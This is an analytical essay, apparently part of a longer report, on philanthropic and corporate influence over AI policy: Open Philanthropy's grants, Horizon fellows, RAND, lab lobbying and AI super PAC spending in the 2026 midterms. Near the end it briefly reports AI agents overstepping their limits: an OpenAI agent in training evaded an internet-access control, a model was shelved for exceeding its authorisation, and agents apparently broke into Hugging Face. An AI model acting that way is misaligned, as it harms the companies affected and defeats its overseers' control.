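Other programmes support people earlier in their careers. Longterm Wiki's *ERA* records a grant of about $2.3m from Open Philanthropy in 2025 for two research fellowships on AI risk and a conference on technical AI governance. Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* describes a scheme that gave people flexible support to study for and explore AI policy careers.

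Funders like fellowships because the benefits can last for decades. Berger cites MATS, an AI safety training programme that received its first $250,000 from his organisation in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows. It now takes around 100 at a time and accepts 4–7% of applicants, and MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This figure doesn't measure how many of them MATS brought into the field, because such a selective programme mostly admits people who already wanted to work in it.

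### Whose views the money supports

A funder's outlook is a poor guide to that of the staff it funds. When a researcher published an overview of long-run AI governance in 2022, a reader commented that very few people at CSET worked on AI for longtermist reasons, and the researcher agreed. This was an informed impression, not the result of a staff survey, but it fits how think tanks hire. CSET needs people who can read Chinese procurement records or explain chip manufacturing, and few of them come from the small movement that shares its main donor's philosophy.

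An analyst may study chip exports because she wants the United States to stay ahead of China, while the donor funds her study because it fears a catastrophe. The work can go ahead without either persuading the other. A donor can still shape what a think tank publishes by choosing which projects to fund, even if nobody there changes their mind.

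## The argument that impartial funders are one more interest group

Because donors have this power over which projects go ahead, sceptics conclude that philanthropists who claim to act for everyone are an interest group like any other. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The people who fund AI governance hold particular beliefs, such as that AI may cause a worldwide catastrophe.
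2. They give money to people who share those beliefs.
3. Those people gain careers and political influence.
4. So the donors and their grantees act as an interest group, even if they sincerely call themselves impartial.

The first premise is true but proves little, because even a perfectly impartial funder needs some belief about which problems are large to decide where to send money.

The second claim is about half true. The Horizon Institute's government fellowship began as an Open Philanthropy project. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) found a planning document from August 2022 that called for candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also endorsed "ideological diversity" and didn't require any particular worldview. People can share an interest in a subject without agreeing about it, although those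 who expect a catastrophe are more likely to want to study one. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewer had expected, but 17 people are too few to settle how like-minded the field is.

Careers are easy to document, but influence comes and goes. Kalish, in *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the AI safety movement in the US and China between 2015 and 2024, argues that it failed to win lasting influence over policy in either country. In the US, early interest under President Biden gave way to pressure for deregulation. This doesn't refute the sceptics, since an interest group that loses is still an interest group. The careers may matter more to their case, because an analyst who has spent ten years on AI catastrophes would lose standing, and perhaps a job, if the danger turned out to be small. (So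 would a researcher on algorithmic bias if bias turned out to be easy to fix.)

### Does it matter that nobody profits?

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what counts as an interest. Political scientists often separate sectional groups, which defend their members' livelihoods, from cause groups, which promote a belief. Olson's farmers want a tariff because it raises the price of their crop, whereas a campaigner against the death penalty gains no money if she succeeds.

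This difference can seem unimportant to someone who disagrees with the cause. A start-up that can't afford a licence to train AI models loses just as much whether the law's backers wanted profits or safety. Neither side of the abortion debate regards the other's advocacy groups as neutral just because their donors have no financial stake.

But the difference matters for predicting what a group will do. A group that wants money can accept compensation and drop its demand. A cause group has less use for compensation, but new evidence might change its members' minds, at least if they are honest with themselves. The two also need different safeguards, because selling shares removes a financial conflict of interest but doesn't change what someone believes.

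### Reich's democratic objection

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, objects to donors' power whatever their motives. He wrote *Just Giving*, a book on philanthropy's place in a democratic society. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* (2026), an edited transcript of his July 2026 debate on the subject with Coefficient's Alexander Berger, Reich defines big philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence". He thinks citizens should scrutinize it before being grateful for it, because it is a form of power. His example is Bill Gates, who sees a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising and decides to launch a pilot in the US. Reich says he also has ideas about education when he exercises, but schools don't have to deal with them.

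Taxpayers also help pay for the influence. Berger says a donor in the top tax bracket may get an effective subsidy approaching 2:1, while a person who doesn't itemise deductions gets none. If that means nearly two public dollars for each private one, a $3m gift costs the donor a little over $1m and the public nearly $2m in lost tax.

Berger replies that a billionaire's giving is broadly the same kind of act as that of someone who gives a few hundred dollars, because both are trying to realise their own vision of a good world. He thinks Reich's demand for public justification leaves too little room for individual freedom. This reply seems weak against the Gates example, because a small donor can't change what a school teaches. Reich adds that a right to express one's values doesn't include a right to a tax subsidy for doing so.

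Berger's better reply is that funders can help people whom elections leave out. Children who need a malaria vaccine can't vote in the US and have too little money to interest drug companies. People who would move to a city if it had more housing can't vote there yet. Foreigners whom an American AI model might harm can't vote in the US either. But none of these people can dismiss a funder who misjudges what they need. Such mistakes are harder to detect in AI policy, because a trial can show whether a malaria vaccine works but not whether an AI law prevented a catastrophe.

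Reich doesn't want to abolish large-scale philanthropy. He thinks it can pay for long experiments that markets and elected governments neglect, and then ask the public, usually through a legislature, to adopt the ones that succeed. He calls this an audition. He even advises newly rich AI workers to consider giving through Coefficient. (Reich used to sit on the board of GiveWell, from which Coefficient grew, and Asterisk receives money from Coefficient.)

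But he also warns that the danger of plutocracy grows as philanthropists try to change public policy, which is the purpose of a governance grant. A think tank that publishes a draft bill for Congress to accept or reject fits his idea of an audition fairly well. Paying for staff in the offices that will judge the bill fits it badly, because the bill's backers are then helping to pay people who help assess it.

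The objection will be stronger if the expected AI money arrives. Berger estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected with Anthropic may hold $400bn for charity, and he finds it plausible that they will spend 10% a year, or $40bn. Reich points out that the wealthy have usually given only 1% to 1.5% a year. At that rate, they would give $4bn to $6bn a year, still several times what Coefficient directed in 2025.

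### The reporting on fellows and RAND

In October 2023 Politico turned the general worry into a specific accusation by reporting that Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3m for the first group of fellows. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay fellows' salaries.

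Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that the findings showed an organisation "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" is too strong, since Politico got many of the placements from Horizon's own website. The funding was harder to trace, because Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, wouldn't tell Politico what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the congressional ethics office, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to hide the fellows' ties to their funder.

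Critics inferred that the fellows would steer Congress towards catastrophic risks and away from present ones. Politico didn't identify any provision that a fellow had written to please a donor. Zwetsloot said that Horizon pursued no particular policy goals and didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Heinrich's office said that the senator made his own decisions, and Young's office said that its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Senate offices would be unlikely to say otherwise, so these answers are weak evidence. Zwetsloot argued more persuasively that Congress lacks technical staff and that, without the fellows, companies' lobbyists would fill the gap.

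The second inference concerned money. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy's head of AI governance sat on Anthropic's board, though without a financial stake. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic because only a few large companies could cope with it. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that rules for frontier models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed it because it looked like "picking winners". Clark's opposition makes it less likely that advocates of licensing were secretly working for Anthropic's profits.

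The evidence about RAND is stronger. In an April 2023 email, Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist there, wrote that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he did so because the proposal wasn't final. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had also given the White House substantial written drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI, especially for the section that required developers of powerful models to report on their training and safety tests.

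Senator Ted Cruz recounts that reporting in a letter to RAND published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He adds that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made in testimony to Congress. He writes that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had acknowledged that RAND helped with the order, and that a spokesperson then described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. That is consistent with RAND having helped, because other staff could have done the work.

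RAND therefore probably did influence the order, but that does not show that Open Philanthropy's money influenced RAND. RAND says its rules prevent funders from shaping its conclusions, and Matheny had led CSET, which Open Philanthropy also funded, years before the 2023 grants. Open Philanthropy may have funded RAND because RAND's leaders already held these views. Cruz goes well beyond the evidence when he calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, since most of its money came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune.

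President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That year Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500m, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses government records to describe an earlier case. While Matheny worked in the Biden White House, he hired Ben Buchanan from CSET. Buchanan then helped design limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later asked the Trump administration to keep. Georgetown University paid Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan said that he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

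The Washington Examiner concedes that such ties don't show donors dictating anyone's opinions, and that donors often support people who already agree with them. Judging by the public record, this selection explains the shared views better than donor control does. That may not reassure people who reject the cause, because a donor who funds twenty sincere advisers with the same outlook makes that outlook more prominent in Washington, even if every adviser says only what they believe.

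### Loyalty to one's own country

Nationalists make a different complaint, which would apply even if every fellow disclosed their funding. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) describes effective altruism as a movement that asks Americans to care less about America, and warns that employees' gains from AI companies' share sales will make a few organisations close to the movement very powerful. The philosophical version of the complaint is that officials have special obligations to the citizens who elect and pay them. On this view, an adviser in a Senate office who gives foreigners' interests the same weight as Americans' is unsuited to the job, just as a lawyer would be if she gave her opponent's interests the same weight as her client's.

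Berger mostly accepts this for governments. He told Reich that his ethical obligations don't stop at the US border, but that the US government's legitimacy and conduct largely do. A private donor is therefore free to care equally about people everywhere, but an official whose salary that donor pays is not free to act on that view against the interests of the country she serves. The tax subsidy for donations complicates even the donor's freedom, because fellow citizens cover part of the gift.

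The best reply is that the two loyalties rarely conflict in practice. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, a small cut in the risk of catastrophe would be worth trillions of dollars to Americans alone, so a patriot has good reason to support it. Buchanan describes his career as an effort to ensure that the United States, and not China, leads the world in AI. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes national security hawks and effective altruists as being on the same side of the argument over export controls. Those controls are one of the network's best-known policies and are meant to keep America ahead, so it is hard to portray the network as indifferent to America.

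The reply fails where the loyalties conflict, as they do over a policy that moves danger abroad. Nationalists are right that an elected official should know which standard her adviser is using. But they would need a further argument to show that foreigners' interests should count for nothing, and few accounts of patriotism claim that they should.

### Whether one community crowded out another

Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as biased decisions by software already in use, object that a small group of like-minded people has set the agenda. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument, that concern about unlikely but enormous disasters diverts talent, money and attention from harms already happening, often to marginalised people. AI safety researchers respond with the scoping argument,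 that demands for justice or inclusivity are often too vague for an engineer to carry out.

The fullest study of the safety community's culture is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024). They examined how the community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They conclude that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at a technology company and spends her evenings reading safety research on the forums. Members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives the community a continuing say in public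 debate.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, cites the study for the claim that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. In Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, the study's lead author, says that research funded by the tobacco industry carries disclosures, but that she and her colleagues have seen forum users advise each other not to mention a project's link to effective altruism.

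She also says that some computer science professors took grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund without asking what the fund was for. It backed longtermist causes until his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022. Those professors didn't already believe in the causes, which counts against the premise that funders pick people who agree with them, but the money still bought research time for the fund's purposes.

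Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left the AI ethics community out of their analysis, so their study can't show whether AI safety is unusually closed. Roytburg and Miller compared the two fields by sorting 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 according to their safety and ethics keywords, then mapping co-authorship. Overall, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, so both groups work mostly within their own field, safety researchers slightly more so. The fields may be less separate than the 83.1% figure suggests, because 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both.

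The same data show little sign that safety funding has crowded out ethics research. The sample has 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety. That balance partly reflects the choice of conferences, two of which specialise in ethics, and it doesn't show how many ethics papers there would have been without the safety money. *From paperclips to bombs*, a text analysis of the AI safety community's discussions, found that they shifted towards more tangible risks after ChatGPT's release and that most authors wrote about the whole range of risks.

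Congress is a better place to look for crowding out, because its attention is scarcer than journal space. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Politico that legislators might deal with AI once and then move on. Events in 2026 partly support him, since neither discrimination nor jobs is among the three subjects of the Super Intelligence Force's risk study. But present harms haven't disappeared from politics, as the state attorneys general's lawsuit against OpenAI shows, though the federal executive gives them less attention than the ethics researchers want.

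The line between present and speculative harms has also shifted since 2023, when Venkatasubramanian called the focus on catastrophic AI risk "speculative science fiction". The Hugging Face break-in was far less serious than human extinction, but it weakens the argument that officials who prepared for a loss of control were wasting their time.

### How far to discount a partial adviser

Suppose a senator thinks a licensing bill is as likely to be good as bad, and asks an adviser about it. How much a recommendation should move her depends on how often that adviser would recommend a bad bill:

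odds after advice = odds before × P(recommends | good bill) / P(recommends | bad bill)

With illustrative numbers, this gives:

| Adviser | Recommends a good bill | Recommends a bad bill | Senator's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence closely | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Sincere, but leans towards regulation | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Lobbyist whose client gains either way | 100% | 100% | 50% |
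| Believer whom no evidence would move | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The last two advisers have opposite motives but are equally useless to her. The sceptics are right that sincerity and the lack of a financial stake aren't enough to put an adviser in the top row, so a claim to be impartial needs checking. But to show that all advisers are equally partial, they would have to show that every adviser belongs in the same row. Neither the reporting on Horizon and RAND nor the study by Ahmed and colleagues measures that.

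The table does not account for donors selecting the advisers. If ten independent advisers from the second row all recommended the bill, the senator could be about 98% confident in it. But she might learn little more from their agreement than from a single recommendation if one donor had chosen all ten for their shared outlook. She can allow for that only if she knows who chose them.

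## Do companies' policy positions follow their profits?

A senator can judge a company's advice better if she knows how closely its positions follow its profits. One view is that a company opposes rules that cost it more than they bring in, and supports rules that burden its rivals more than itself. Another is that some companies accept rules or losses that their rivals refuse, because the people who run them care about the result.

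Put as arithmetic, a company that cares only about profit supports a rule when

R + T > C

C is the company's own cost of complying, and R is the profit it gains because the rule burdens rivals. T is whatever else the rule is worth to the company, such as more trust from customers or a lower chance of a stricter law. Conviction adds V, the value that the company's leaders put on the benefit to everyone else:

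R + T + V > C

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs a lab $20m a year. If the rule also earns the lab $15m by slowing its rivals and heads off a stricter law that would have cost it $10m, the lab comes out $5m ahead and supports the rule even without conviction. Its support is evidence of conviction only when those two benefits add up to less than the rule's cost. Opposition is ambiguous too, since a lab that cares about safety may still think a particular bill is badly drafted.

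### What the systematic studies found

In 2020, before proposing the AI Act, the European Commission asked the public how it should regulate AI. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 of the 1,216 responses, leaving out private citizens, respondents from outside the EU and those who hadn't identified themselves. Respondents scored six possible dangers of AI, such as discrimination, and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The researchers averaged each set of scores and used regression to predict the average for each type of respondent.

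| Respondents | Number | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Universities and research institutes | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer groups | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses worried least and wanted the loosest rules, as the profit view predicts, but on average even they rated mandatory requirements as important. They were also less keen on strict rules in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector, where they had more to lose. Their predicted score was about 4.4 in a country with the weakest AI sector and about 4.1 in one with the strongest.

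A business gives up nothing by answering a questionnaire, however, and one that scored the dangers low may have believed its answers. The business category also combined large companies such as Thales, a French aerospace firm, with start-ups and trade associations, so the averages can't show whether one AI company behaves differently from another. The responses predate ChatGPT by more than two years.

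Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts how the industry influences US policy. They held 17 interviews in early 2024 with congressional staff, researchers and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Four methods came up most often:

- *Agenda-setting* (15 of 17 interviews) means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider at all, for example by arguing that regulation would lose America an arms race with China.
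- *Advocacy* (13) includes private meetings, dinners and briefings.
- *Academic capture* (10) happens when researchers depend on companies for money or computing power and so have a reason to study what suits them.
- *Information management* (9) means withholding awkward facts, such as what data a model was trained on, while publicising favourable ones.

A former congressional staffer explained why companies like to argue about technical details. The staffer compared these arguments to debating strategy with the military using its own statistics, which it knows far better than any critic does.

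Most of the 17 experts interviewed feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those thought that barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most also thought that companies had not yet captured US policy. These counts reflect which methods of influence the experts noticed and don't measure how much any method changed a law.

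The interviewees said a company might support regulation because its leaders are sincere, or because they want to look good beside an unpopular rival. They added that a large company might want its existing practices written into law, so that competitors have to spend money to catch up. In that case C is close to zero and R is positive, so support is profitable.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge extend the suspicion to safety work. They argue that companies use protective technologies to influence the law in two ways. The first is to avoid it. For example, a company trains on synthetic data and then treats its data operations as outside the scope of privacy law. The second is to change what regulators aim for. A company publishes evaluations and alignment methods, and regulators come to rely on these voluntary, industry-controlled standards instead of writing their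 own. Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had the same worry about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

Yew and Judge describe an effect that safety work can have, but that effect does not show why anyone did the work. A lab whose staff feared a catastrophe would publish the same evaluations. A lab reveals more about its motives by how it responds when legislators propose to make its voluntary practices compulsory.

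### Different companies on the same bills

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100m to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed new agency and to limit the state's power to enforce the law before any harm occurred. After legislators made most of the changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. The governor vetoed it.

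SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires much less. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated a version much closer to SB 53 and signed it that December.

Companies have also fought over *pre-emption*, where a federal law overrides state laws. Following one set of national rules costs companies less than following fifty sets of state rules, and pre-emption without any national rules costs them even less. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

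| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Google and Meta opposed; Elon Musk of xAI supported |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Had asked the White House for relief from state rules | Opposed | Andreessen Horowitz supported |
| SB 53 (2025) | Wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead | Endorsed before it passed | Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed |
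| RAISE Act (2025) | Welcomed the signed version | Criticised an early version, welcomed the signed one | Leading the Future campaigned against its co-author |

Anthropic was more favourable to regulation than OpenAI on three of the four measures. But it also asked for a less demanding version of SB 1047 before supporting it, and one of its founders criticised the RAISE Act when the bill was at its most demanding. People who cared about safety might have done the same if they thought the early versions were clumsy, but the profit view predicts both actions more directly.

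Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence of conviction because the company already published a safety framework, so the law added little to its expenses. Its opposition to the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws is better evidence, because the ban would have saved Anthropic and every other lab compliance costs. But the ban would also have saved rivals the cost of matching Anthropic's practices, so Anthropic may have had a commercial reason to oppose it.

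OpenAI moved towards Anthropic's position in September 2026, when it endorsed four California bills. Lehane attributed the change to more capable AI, but the Hugging Face break-in happened and voters turned hostile in the same few months, and both made some kind of law more likely. A company that expects regulation anyway gains from helping to write it, which raises T, so OpenAI's change fits both views.

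### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

The best-known accusation that a lab's safety concerns serve its profits came in October 2025 from David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Jack Clark of Anthropic had published an essay about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and said it was to blame for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

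Amodei answered a week later that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500m. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no commercial sense. He wrote that Anthropic would prefer a national standard and had backed the state law because Congress was too slow.

The reply is convincing about SB 53's effect on start-ups, since a law that exempts them can't do much to keep them out. It doesn't rule out a narrower charge, that Anthropic gains because OpenAI, Google and xAI have to spend money to match what it already does. Start-ups might also suffer under other state laws without this exemption, though Anthropic isn't responsible for every state's bills.

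Those who allege capture have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that allege capture when doing so serves their own interests, and they include Andreessen Horowitz's statements among their examples.

### Lobbying and election money

In federal disclosures for 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3m on lobbying, and Meta about $26m. The year before, OpenAI reported $1.76m and Anthropic $720,000. Higher spending fits either view, because a company that wants strict rules also has to pay lobbyists. The totals can also mislead about whether a company's lobbying supports or opposes regulation. A congressional staffer told Wei's team that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, so a company can support a bill publicly while its association fights it.

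Election donors have to choose which side to support. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes Leading the Future as wanting light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25m each. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife were also among its largest donors, and he had been expected to add a second $25m. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* reports that the main committee had received $76m by 14 October. If the couple's first gift was also $25m, these donors provided nearly all of that money.

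The opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40m in two instalments during 2026 to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, on condition that none of it went towards influencing federal elections. The condition separates Anthropic from the election campaign less than it seems to, because having $40m for public education lets the nonprofit spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Amodei also gave $1m of his own money to a super PAC (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

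Public First Action doesn't have to name those other donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculates that the network's super PACs received at least $5.5m from undisclosed donors, and presents this as ironic for a group that campaigns for transparency. At the time, Leading the Future named all its donors, although it also funded a nonprofit that didn't.

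According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept reported in October that the Leading the Future network had routed more than $30m through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. Secrecy is poor evidence of motive, since donors on both sides might want to avoid criticism.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats both camps as a single operation. It estimates that AI developers and a few named executives and investors gave more than $180m to political groups before the midterms. For a critic of money in politics, Anthropic's and Andreessen's gifts raise the same problem, whatever the donors' motives.

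### What the midterms showed

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures, compiled when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54m | More than $63m, by its own count |
| The Bores primary | $8m against him | $15m for him |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

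Stan cites a narrower count from the tracker Tech Influence Watch, in which all AI super PACs together spent $79m across 68 House and Senate seats. Totals for whole networks can include other costs and may double-count money moved between committees.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates that the two networks spent $21.3m on his race, or 42% of the $50.7m they put into primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future therefore defeated one supporter of AI regulation, but the winner was another. It may still have frightened legislators elsewhere out of introducing AI bills, but that would be hard to detect because such decisions leave no record.

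Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Many of their ads weren't about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting MAGA and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Hashim and Irwin reported that Leading the Future spent $200,000 on a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. This pattern fits donors who want members of Congress to remember who helped them far better than donors who want to change voters' minds about AI.

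The exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8m on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House with Public First's help.

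None of this shows how many votes the money changed. Democrats won both chambers, with 260 House seats according to National Memo's *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke*. A wave that large defeats Republicans whoever funds them, and most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost. Shortly before the election, Rouhandeh's (2026) *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* reported that pro-AI groups had spent $18.5m on Republicans and $11m on Democrats. With more of their money behind Republicans, these groups would have done badly even if no voter had cared about AI.

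The win rates in the table are no more informative. Leading the Future's rate looks better because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Molly White, the founder of Tech Influence Watch, keeps a similar tally for crypto and AI money combined. Her *Election results* reports that the spenders got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats. A committee can build such a record by backing likely winners, without changing any results.

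Voters disliked the industry. Two thirds said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But other issues mattered more to many of them. In surveys by the progressive pollster Data for Progress, 41% of swing voters named the economy, jobs and the cost of living as their main concern, according to Corbett's *Post-Midterms Report Stresses Economic Populism Propelled Democrats to Victory*.

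AI money was also a small part of the total. Inquisitr's *Trump's super PAC MAGA Inc. spent $471 million in midterms Republicans lost* (2026) reports the spending of Trump's own super PAC from federal filings released on 3 December. The $471m is about six times what Tech Influence Watch counted for all AI super PACs, and Republicans still lost their majorities.

The donors' own behaviour is better evidence about motives than the results are. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give the second $25m. Hashim and Irwin attribute his retreat to a backlash among employees. Altman gave a more practical reason to doubt such donations in October, when he said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. The two explanations are compatible. A lab whose researchers can leave for a rival loses money if it offends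 them, so its employees' convictions can change its position even if its executives care only about profit.

### Pauses and other losses

A company may be able to endorse a bill at no cost, but it loses revenue when it delays a product. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI says that it stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

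OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around a control on its internet access. On 28 September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions are evidence that labs sometimes slow down without a government making them, but shareholders also had reasons to want them. Once OpenAI knew that its agents could break into another company, a second break-in would have been much harder to defend in court. It would also have come at a bad time, because both labs were valued at close to $1tn and preparing to list their shares, according to Campaign Legal Center. If a second incident would have cut a lab's value by 5%, or $50bn, a pause that made one less likely by two percentage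 points would be worth $1bn to its owners.

The shelved model is slightly better evidence of conviction than the pauses, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and the public hadn't seen it cause any harm. Yet a model that exceeds its authority is also a worse product, and business customers might well not have trusted it.

A coming share sale can no longer explain Anthropic's policy positions, because the company is now listed. Foley & Lardner's *The Growth Equity Docket Vol. 1 No. 12* (2026), a law firm's newsletter of 3 December, gives the closing price of Anthropic's shares as $110.76, up from $73.85 eight days earlier. A listed company still has a reputation to protect, but its shareholders can sell at once if a pause hurts revenue. A costly pause now, without an incident to prompt it, would be harder to explain as preparation for a sale.

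Anthropic has also turned down business for reasons unrelated to an accident. In 2025 it stopped serving companies under Chinese ownership, which cost it sales, though it also kept its models from potential competitors. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, although a contract worth up to $200m was at stake. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to other government contractors, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

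OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits, so the two companies' principles may have differed less than their results. Anthropic also got some commercial benefit from the dispute, since its app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart, but its executives could hardly have counted on that when they risked losing the government as a customer.

### Which evidence separates the two views

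Profit clearly affects companies' policy positions on average. It explains why businesses wanted looser rules than other groups did in the European consultation, and why the gap was wider where the AI industry was stronger. It also explains why investors with large stakes in AI paid for most of the campaign against regulation. Sincere belief could explain these patterns only if the people with the most money at stake also happened to be the least worried about AI.

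Profit doesn't explain as well why OpenAI and Anthropic took different sides on SB 1047 and SB 53, since they sell similar products and are worth similar sums. Part of the reason may be commercial. Anthropic depends more on business customers, who may pay extra for a cautious supplier, so a safety law could be worth more to Anthropic than to OpenAI. This explains the Pentagon dispute less well, because there Anthropic risked losing that kind of customer.

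Many of the most publicised acts don't show whether companies' policy positions follow their profits. A company would have reason to do what OpenAI did in turning towards regulation, to pause as companies did after the break-in, or to give to Public First Action as Anthropic did, whether it was sincere or shrewd.

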